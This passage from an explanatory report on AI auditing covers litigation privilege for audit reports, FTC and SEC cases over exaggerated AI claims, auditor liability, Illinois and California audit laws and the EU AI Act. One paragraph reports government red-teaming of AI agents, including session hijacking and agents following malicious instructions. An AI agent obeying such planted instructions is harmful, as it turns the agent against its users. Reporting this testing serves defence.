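When customers sued and asked for the report, the court applied a two-part test. The first part was whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, which nobody disputed. The second was whether Mandiant would have produced much the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and Capital One had to prove that it would not have. The bank argued that a report for business purposes would have focused on repairs, but the court was not persuaded because the two contracts were almost identical. In June 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga upheld an earlier order to give the customers the report. They received it under a protective order, which limits how the parties may use and share evidence, so the report did not become public.

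The bank had also sent the report to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators, its accountant and a general company mailbox. The court treated this as evidence that the bank needed the report for business reasons. It did not decide whether the sharing had waived any protection, and attorney-client privilege was not at issue. The ruling therefore does not mean that a report loses its protection whenever a regulator sees it.

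Capital One complained that the decision would force companies to hire an unfamiliar investigator after every breach. Judge Trenga replied that a company could use separate contracts or separate teams from the same firm. He discussed two earlier cases in which companies had kept their investigation reports protected. The retailer Target had run a second, unprotected investigation into how its breach happened, and the credit bureau Experian had not given the full report to its own incident-response team. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) describes the ruling as the latest in a series and suggests that companies prepare for this before a breach.

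An ordinary AI audit is even harder to protect, because Capital One faced a near-certain lawsuit. If the pharmacy chatbot has not hurt anyone, a lawsuit is only possible, so an audit before launch would probably fail the first part of the test. If the company bought the audit to win customers, it would probably fail the second part too.

Sharing a privileged report with an outsider usually gives up attorney-client privilege. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question do not let a company show a document to a regulator and then claim privilege against private plaintiffs, although Congress has made an exception for banks that share documents with their supervisors. Work-product protection can survive some sharing, but disclosure to an opponent usually ends it, and a regulator investigating the company may count as an opponent.

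Marketing staff work for the company, so sending them the report does not automatically waive the privilege. But they rarely need legal advice about dosing errors, and their names on the distribution list suggest that the report had a commercial purpose. If they quote a favorable page in an advertisement, the company loses protection for that page. A court may then order the company to release other pages on the same subject, so that it can't mislead people by publishing only the favorable parts.

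The FRONTIER Act would require developers and IVOs to keep unredacted IVO reports for at least five years. It would exempt reports held by the government from public-records requests, but the exemption would not stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy.

### When an audit claim is itself illegal

Even a favorable audit can create liability if the company exaggerates the result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal ban on deceptive business practices, has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it advertises test results, the tests must support what it says.

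In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of advertising "zero gender or racial bias" without adequate evidence. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used images of about 100,000 people. In April 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, the detector was 53% accurate, slightly better than chance, and the FTC alleged that it had learned to classify only academic writing. Both companies settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

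The chatbot's maker could repeat Workado's mistake even if its audit were honest. Suppose the auditor found that 99.7% of the chatbot's answers to English questions gave acceptable doses, and the company advertised that figure to pharmacies whose customers mostly ask in Spanish. The figure would mislead those pharmacies even though it was accurate for the test.

State officials can bring similar cases. Texas's attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures or have an independent auditor check them. A company that exaggerates the results of its own audit could therefore have to pay for an outside one.

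Certifiers can break the same rules. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

The FTC has since become more cautious about some AI cases. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier actions that might burden AI development, and in December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That case was about how customers might misuse a product. False claims about accuracy or testing remain risky, since the FTC brought the Workado case under the same administration. A first offense often brings no fine, but breaching a settlement order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

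**Claims to investors.** Securities law forbids misleading statements about matters important to investors. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its drive-through system eliminated the need for human order-takers, although most orders still required human help. The SEC also formed a unit in 2025 whose work includes combating fraud involving AI.

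These cases were about what the AI did, but the same rules apply if a company tells investors that it passed an audit. Courts often dismiss vague boasts such as "we take safety seriously", but "outside auditors found no serious risks" is specific enough to be false. Investors who sue for securities fraud must generally show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. If the chief executive had read a bad audit report before the company made the claim, that would be strong evidence of this.

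**Frontier safety statements.** California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that bar frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with their safety frameworks. California's ban took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois, although that state's framework and audit duties begin a year later. Penalties in New York and Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law does not let private individuals sue over violations.

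Statements made in good faith are exempt. The exemption would probably cover a developer that reasonably relied on an auditor's honest mistake, but probably not one that announced "independent experts confirmed that we follow our framework" knowing that the experts had read only two chapters. These bans do not cover the pharmacy chatbot's dosing claims, which fall under ordinary consumer law. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of the three states' frontier legislation.

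### Who can sue the auditor?

A client can sue its auditor for breaking their contract or doing careless work. Auditors often limit this risk by capping damages in the contract, sometimes at the amount of their fee.

A contract between the auditor and the company usually doesn't bind outsiders who relied on the report. American courts have long worried about letting too many of these outsiders sue for financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for ordinary negligence, because one careless error could expose accountants to claims from an unlimited number of people. Many states now allow claims by a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the report. The pharmacy chain might have a claim if the auditor knew it would read the report before buying the chatbot, but a stranger who found the report online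 probably would not.

Courts are more willing to hear claims over physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, though she had bought the shoes from a shop. The customer with the damaged liver might make a similar argument if she had relied on an auditor's seal, but courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI.

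The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune under federal and state law from claims over the catastrophic risks of a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The claimant must show that the IVO intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very likely outweigh the benefit. An IVO that skipped half its tests to save money would probably escape liability even if people died. An IVO that complied with its legal obligations and the government's guidelines could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

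The immunity is even broader for financial losses. If an IVO knowingly approved dangerous safeguards and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the property's owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations. An IVO could still lose its license, but the bill's section on IVOs sets fines only for violations by developers.

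An earlier version appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft. It still referred to the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person, which makes sense for a vaccine but not for an AI audit. The July bill dropped that passage and kept the immunity.

The sponsors have drawn little attention to the provision. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* mentioned the shield when describing the June draft, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill leaves it out. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the June draft promised that people would keep their existing rights to sue, including over defective products. That may be true of claims against developers, but the draft would have removed most claims against IVOs after a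 catastrophe.

The best argument for the shield is that there might be no IVOs without it. A $1 billion claim could bankrupt an organization the size of METR, and insurers might refuse to cover such a claim. A law that requires developers to hire IVOs can't work if nobody takes the job. Even with the shield, injured people could still sue the developer, which usually has more money.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that IVOs would have other reasons to do good work. They would need a good reputation to attract developers, and the Commerce Department could revoke their licenses for biased or shoddy assessments. However, a developer may prefer a lenient IVO, and Arthur Andersen acted dishonestly despite its reputation.

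AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose and pay their own IVOs. The essay is criticizing who picks the IVO, but its objection also weakens the case for immunity, because immunity would remove one of the few penalties for going easy on a paying client. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk. However, insurers may be unable to price or cover the largest disasters.

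Congress could choose something between full liability and near-total immunity. It could cap the damages an IVO owes at a multiple of its fee, or shield it from liability for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. Either rule would let small organizations conduct assessments while still penalizing serious carelessness.

The House referred the bill to committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if the bill passes, it would not protect the auditor of a pharmacy chatbot, because the immunity covers only catastrophic risks of frontier models.

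### Is it safer not to look?

A company that avoids an audit can still lose in court, because a claimant can also win by showing that the company *should* have known about the danger. If competitors test whether their chatbots recommend excessive doses and one company refuses, its refusal can look careless, especially if an email shows that its managers feared what an audit might find. Discovery also covers complaint logs and staff messages, which may show that the company had notice of the danger even without an audit.

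To roughly estimate when an audit helps and when it hurts, assume there is a 30% chance that the chatbot has a serious dosing fault, and an 80% chance that an audit would find the fault if it exists. While the fault remains, there is a 10% chance each year that it causes a $400,000 injury. The customer wins half of the resulting lawsuits if the company did not know about the fault. If it knew and did nothing, she wins 90% of them, and punitive damages triple the award.

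| What the company does | Expected damages per year |
|---|---|
| Gets no audit | $6,000 |
| Gets an audit and fixes what it finds | $1,200 |
| Gets an audit and ignores what it finds | $27,120 |

With these invented numbers, an audit reduces the company's expected damages by $4,800 a year if it makes the repairs, and more than quadruples those damages if it doesn't. The saving is less than many audits would cost, so a small company that cares only about lawsuits might reasonably skip one. A company with 50 times as many customers could save far more. The calculation leaves out the main benefit, which is that fewer people get hurt.

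Fixing a fault quickly gives the company useful evidence. Suppose it had blocked painkiller questions on March 9, added the filter in April and passed a retest with new questions. If a different fault hurt someone in June, the company could show the jury that it looked for dangers and fixed them quickly. That would not excuse the new fault, but it would make it harder to portray the company as indifferent.

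A repair is usually worthwhile even after an injury. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. The rule exists so that companies don't leave products dangerous for fear of seeming to admit fault. The claimant may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was possible if the company denies it. Many courts do not extend the rule to a report that analyzes the accident.

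### A private audit or a public one?

An audit directed by lawyers makes the most sense after an injury, or when a lawsuit is likely. The company then needs frank advice about what went wrong, and it has a realistic claim to keep that advice secret if it separates this work from routine testing. To strengthen the claim, it should give the lawyers' investigators their own contract and questions, and limit who sees their report. Another team can find and fix the fault in the meantime.

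But keeping an audit secret has drawbacks. Engineers can't fix a problem if the lawyers withhold the details, and customers have no reason to trust a report they can't read. The company may not be able to use the report in its own defense either. If it shows the jury a privileged audit to prove that it was careful, it will probably have to let the customer's lawyer see the unfavorable parts too.

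A company that commissions a routine audit before launch should assume that any report could become public. Its claim to secrecy is weak, so routing the work through lawyers brings little benefit and sacrifices much of the trust the audit was meant to earn. A public audit gives claimants a list of the product's faults, but the list is much less useful to them if it includes a repair date for each fault. The company should therefore set aside money and staff for repairs before the audit starts.

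The FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days and to explain the redactions. They could still ask their lawyers to commission a separate private review, but it would not replace the public one.

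## How do United States authorities view audits?

American authorities increasingly want outsiders to check AI companies, but few require it. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Two new California laws set rules for auditors but don't require any company to hire one. No federal law requires a frontier developer to have an audit, so the federal government relies on voluntary tests and companies' promises. Intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026 added to the political pressure for stronger measures, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationwide.

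| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Makes employers get a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools | Required since 2023 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Makes large frontier developers get a yearly audit | Required from January 1, 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Makes some AI auditors register and follow rules of conduct | Required from January 1, 2029 |
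| California's SB 813 | Lets auditors apply for a state designation | Voluntary; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| June 2026 executive order | Sets up a federal review of new frontier models | Voluntary |
| Federal testing agreements | Give government testers access to some models | Voluntary |
| September 29 accord | Commits six companies to hiring external auditors by December 31 | Voluntary |
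| Virginia's HB 797 | Provides for a study | No duty on companies |
| New York's frontier AI law | Requires safety documents but no audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs | Proposed in Congress |

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers.

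As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training counts toward the computing total. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. The maker of the pharmacy chatbot licenses its model from another company and would not be covered.

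From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to hire one. For example, a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would have to hire an auditor by about April 1. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or later.

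The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also covers reports on new models, regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, and misleading safety statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act limits it to Section 10. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a favorable report to a company that had breached those duties, unless the breach also violated its framework.

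The developer writes its own framework. Suppose the framework requires managers to delay a release if more than five of 20 volunteers can use the model to take over a practice network. Four volunteers succeed, and the developer releases the model. The auditor would have to report that the developer followed its rule, even if four successes seemed alarming. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the rule was strict enough, so a favorable report has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

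In Illinois, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the state does not license or approve auditors, and the developer chooses and pays its own and can hire a different one the next year, much as Gujarat's plants could under the old rules.

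Latham & Watkins expects few organizations to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has roughly a year and a half to build expertise before the 2028 start.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. The developer may make the auditor work at its offices, and may restrict note-taking and the copying or removal of documents. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they could make it hard for the auditor to keep the detailed working papers that accounting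 standards call for. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards" under the Act, so the developer and auditor may have to negotiate over what the auditor can keep.

The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, list the evidence reviewed, and name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

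The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe each redaction and give the reason for it as far as those concerns permit. It can give a redacted version even to state officials who ask to see the report. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit at about $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money might save little by complying the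 first time. The publicity of a lawsuit may be a larger threat than the penalty.

If an audit report describes how a developer broke its framework, the attorney general can use that description to investigate the breach, though an unfavorable report is not itself a violation.

The Illinois agency can designate a federal rule that developers may follow instead of the Act. The rule must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and its requirements for incident reporting and independent audits must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California and New York have similar provisions without the audit condition. Those two states might accept federal incident reporting rules that did not require audits, but Illinois could not. A developer that chose a designated federal rule and then broke it would also violate the Illinois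 Act.

Because the largest developers offer their models nationwide, users in every state could read the Illinois audits.

### New York, Virginia and other states

Two state frontier laws, New York's amended RAISE Act and California's 2025 law, require large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment", because the developer decides how much outside checking to promise. A developer could promise a full audit every year or a few days of outside testing before a major release. New York had initially passed a requirement similar to the one in Illinois, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

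So far, Virginia has provided only for a study, under HB 797. TechNet, the trade association that opposed California's SB 813, listed an Ohio proposal for IVOs and a Connecticut pilot program as other versions of the idea. It fears that developers will face conflicting definitions of best practice in different states.

### California's rules for auditors

California legislators have often proposed audit requirements for AI and then removed them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July 2026 that no bill requiring an independent audit of an AI system had become law in the state. An early version of the 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, would have required large developers to get a yearly audit and send the results to the attorney general. Bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care also lost their audit requirements. Two other companion chatbot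 bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, still required yearly audits at the time of the report.

The committee thought lawmakers were interested in audits but lacked a way to decide who was qualified to do them, what standards to use and how to hold auditors accountable. SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on September 9, 2026, are meant to address these questions.

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. Under the text on GovBuddy, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

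Auditors can choose to seek designation as a sign of quality. No company has to hire an IVO, and the agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods, its funding and any changes in how it is run, starting no earlier than 12 months after its designation. SB 813 requires the agency to have its criteria ready by 2028 but sets no date for the first designation. A company's main incentive to hire an IVO may be legal, because a qualifying audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

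California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, starting January 1, 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. The 2025 version of the bill covered only audits carried out under a state statute, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1405*. California had not passed such a statute, so that version would have regulated almost nobody at first.

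The final definition still leaves out many checks. An auditor that examines whether the pharmacy chatbot's privacy controls meet California law must register, but the same firm may not have to if it only counts excessive doses for a pharmacy chain that wants to compare products.

Registration is easier to get than an IVO designation. Auditors give the agency their contact details, credentials, a description of their services and their usual procedure, including the standards they use. The state publishes this information, but the law doesn't require it to check whether auditors are competent. Auditors must display their registration number in advertisements. Some customers may mistake the number for official approval, so the agency's website must explain that the state does not endorse registered auditors.

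The rules of conduct are more demanding:

- Auditors may not audit their own work. A firm that designed the chatbot's privacy controls could not then audit them.
- Nobody may work on an audit of a company that employed them within the past 12 months, if their job there involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Auditors may not discuss a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
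- The report must disclose anything in the scope that the auditors did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access.
- Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final version, a lead auditor can accept one the day after finishing, so the hope of a job could still influence the audit's conclusion.

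Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors who break the rules can lose their registration after being notified and given a chance to fix the problem or contest it. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the client, so a customer may have no way to tell whether it contained the required warnings.

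### Federal testing and the September accord

President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a federal review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary, so it does not meet Illinois's condition that a federal substitute require independent audits.

The US government tests some frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release.

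In 2025, CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The testers could combine them with another attack to take control of the agent's computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI can also test models without an agreement if their weights are public. In September 2025, it reported that agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models.

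These tests have found faults, but they evaluate particular models and provide little information about how a company makes decisions. A voluntary agreement does not give CAISI the power to stop a release, and a company that passes its tests does not receive a certificate.

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord to hire external auditors by December 31, a year before Illinois will require any. No law sets a penalty for missing the deadline, but the FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, so a company that ignored a public promise to hire an auditor could face some legal risk.

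A company could also meet a deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before the auditor had tested a model or read any internal records. Until the Illinois rules take effect, no state or federal law will specify what an auditor of a frontier AI company may see or what the company must publish. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research speed shows how much the terms of access and publication matter.

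### When agencies order an outside check

Agencies have more power over a company they have accused of breaking the law. To settle the case, the company may agree to outside checks that no statute requires, and it can face penalties if it breaks the agreement.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice accused Meta of discrimination in housing advertisements. It alleged that Meta's algorithms used traits such as race and sex to help decide who saw an ad. Meta agreed to build a system that would make the people who saw a housing ad more like the wider group the advertiser had chosen. In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the vast majority of housing ads. By the end of that year, the difference between the two groups had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of those ads, and 10% or less for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results, and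 a court oversaw the settlement until June 2026.

Meta could therefore fail its check, whereas New York City's hiring law sets no pass mark. The targets covered one kind of ad and a few traits, so compliance with them was much easier to measure than a frontier developer's overall safety.

An official order doesn't guarantee a good audit. In 2012, the FTC finalized an order that required Facebook to get an outside privacy assessment every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica.

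Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The new order lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor, who must gather independent evidence and may not rely mainly on statements by Facebook's managers. The Illinois Act gives state officials no similar power over a frontier developer's choice of auditor.

The FTC has sometimes required outsiders to check only part of the problem. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition software that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using such software for store security for five years. It required outside assessments of Rite Aid's information security but left the company itself to test any similar software it used later.

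### The FRONTIER Act and other proposals

The FRONTIER Act would create a national audit requirement. The Commerce Department would license IVOs, and the largest frontier developers would have to hire one. The Assembly committee's summary of the June discussion draft shows that it would have gone further than Illinois in three ways:

| | Illinois's SB 315 | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| How often the developer must hire a checker | Every year | Twice a year |
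| Main question | Did the developer comply with the law and its own framework? | Did it comply, and were its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Access named in the text | Materials | Materials, staff and records |

In the earlier example, an IVO could have objected that a limit of five successful volunteers was too lenient, whereas an Illinois auditor has to report only whether the company obeyed the limit. The draft also called for the federal government to set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, discipline violators, and refer problems found in audits to the US attorney general. Illinois leaves nearly all of this to the developer and its auditor.

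The bill introduced in July would override much of the frontier legislation in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's condition on federal substitutes would not prevent this, because it governs which federal rules the state may choose to accept, and a federal law that overrides state law applies without the state's consent. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules. But if the Commerce Department licensed lenient IVOs, the states would have less power to demand stricter audits, and the bill would shield those IVOs from most lawsuits.

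The House referred the bill to committees in July 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers should still plan for the 2028 audits unless Congress or a court intervenes.

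California may consider further legislation. A proposal called the Assure Act came to light in December 2026, but it has no legal force. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two California laws signaled more to come from other states and possibly Congress.

### Are the standards ready?

The main argument against these laws is that they rely on a profession that barely exists. BSA (2025), the trade association for business software companies, called AI auditing immature. BSA (2026) then criticized the two California bills as premature because the standards and auditors they depended on did not yet exist.

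BSA's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent late in the debate, argues that California was preparing to designate organizations (IVOs) to check AI before deciding which uses needed an outside check or what the check should cover. The bill did not require an IVO to have minimum experience, accreditation from a recognized body or independently tested methods. The state could therefore give the same designation to a firm that had assessed 50 systems and to one that had assessed none, and customers might trust them equally.

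BSA also feared that "voluntary" audits would become a practical necessity. If courts must treat a qualifying audit as relevant, a company may buy one mainly to show a jury. BSA wanted the law to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The final law only rules out liability based solely on a failure to follow one of its standards.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised similar concerns about both bills. In a joint letter on AB 1405 with TechNet and two other trade groups, it called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it was short of standard procedures, professional rules and resources. In its comments on SB 813, it doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of the bill could understand audits in fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. Lawmakers removed the commission from the bill in August.

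In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the trade association NetChoice urged the Illinois governor to veto the bill or at least remove the audit requirement, which it called "critically flawed". CCIA (2026), which represents technology and communications companies, also warned of practical problems with the audits.

Supporters of the California bills replied that the lack of rules was a reason to create them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that no reliable standards existed for who was qualified to test advanced AI, and that this gap was becoming harder to defend as systems grew more capable. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, liked that an earlier version of SB 813 would have had the state set goals for safety and privacy and independent experts check whether AI systems met them.

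Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, and said government responded to each "by building safeguards", according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic supported his bill, although OpenAI belongs to BSA. In 2024, Anthropic argued that governments should develop third-party testing gradually, through trials, according to the Assembly committee. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing and audits, with the power to block the release of dangerous models.

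The objections are stronger against a mandate than against a registry. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no agreed standards. The first auditors will have to combine accounting rules such as ISAE 3000 with new standards such as AEF-1. The errors in New York City's bias audits show what can go wrong when a mandate takes effect before standards exist, but researchers could find those errors only because the law made employers publish their audits.

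BSA would rather have companies run risk management programs and assess the impact of their own systems. These measures would help the maker of the pharmacy chatbot find dangerous answers and would cost less than an audit. They would do little to reassure a pharmacy that doubts the maker's honesty, because the maker would still be checking itself.

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, which gives developers and auditors time to practice. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a trial audit before the law requires one. The six companies in the September accord could use their first audits as trials. If they publish the contracts as well as the results, Illinois officials could see, before compulsory audits begin, what access the auditors received and which restrictions hindered them.

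## How do authorities outside the United States view audits?

Authorities in other countries also want better checks on AI, but they rarely make companies hire an outside auditor. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, but it lets most providers of high-risk AI systems assess themselves and relies on a voluntary code for outside evaluation of the most capable models. The United Kingdom is trying to build a profession of AI assurance before regulating it, and Singapore has paired companies with testers to learn how to test AI well. None of the three gives companies legal immunity for passing an audit or assessment.

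### Europe's conformity assessments

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and lending, or AI in products that EU law already regulates. The Act's original list of those products includes toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the system meets the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

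For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider assesses its own system. Article 43, as reproduced on the site Springlex, prescribes "internal control" without a *notified body*, an independent organization that a government has designated to assess products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

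New York City would require an independent bias audit of the pharmacy chain's hiring software without setting a standard that the software must meet. In Paris, EU rules will require the software to meet many standards but let its vendor decide whether it does, so a CE mark would show that the vendor itself had judged the software compliant.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body.

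Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and keeps the management system under surveillance afterward. It can also demand access to training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and examine the trained model as a last resort. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI had far less access at the end of 2025.

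Whether a regulated product needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body, depends on the existing law for that product. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 set of amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire one. But some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following official standards, and to do so they must now follow standards for the AI as well. A toymaker that has followed every standard on sharp edges and flammable materials, but none on the high-risk AI inside the toy, would still need a notified body.

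The amendments also change who appoints the assessor in a few cases. If a company builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission will assign any required outside assessment of the system to a notified body. This will mainly affect biometric systems. The provider pays the notified body directly, but the body acts for the Commission, which can replace it if its work is inadequate. Gujarat's reformed pollution audits also took the choice of auditor away from the company being audited.

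### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

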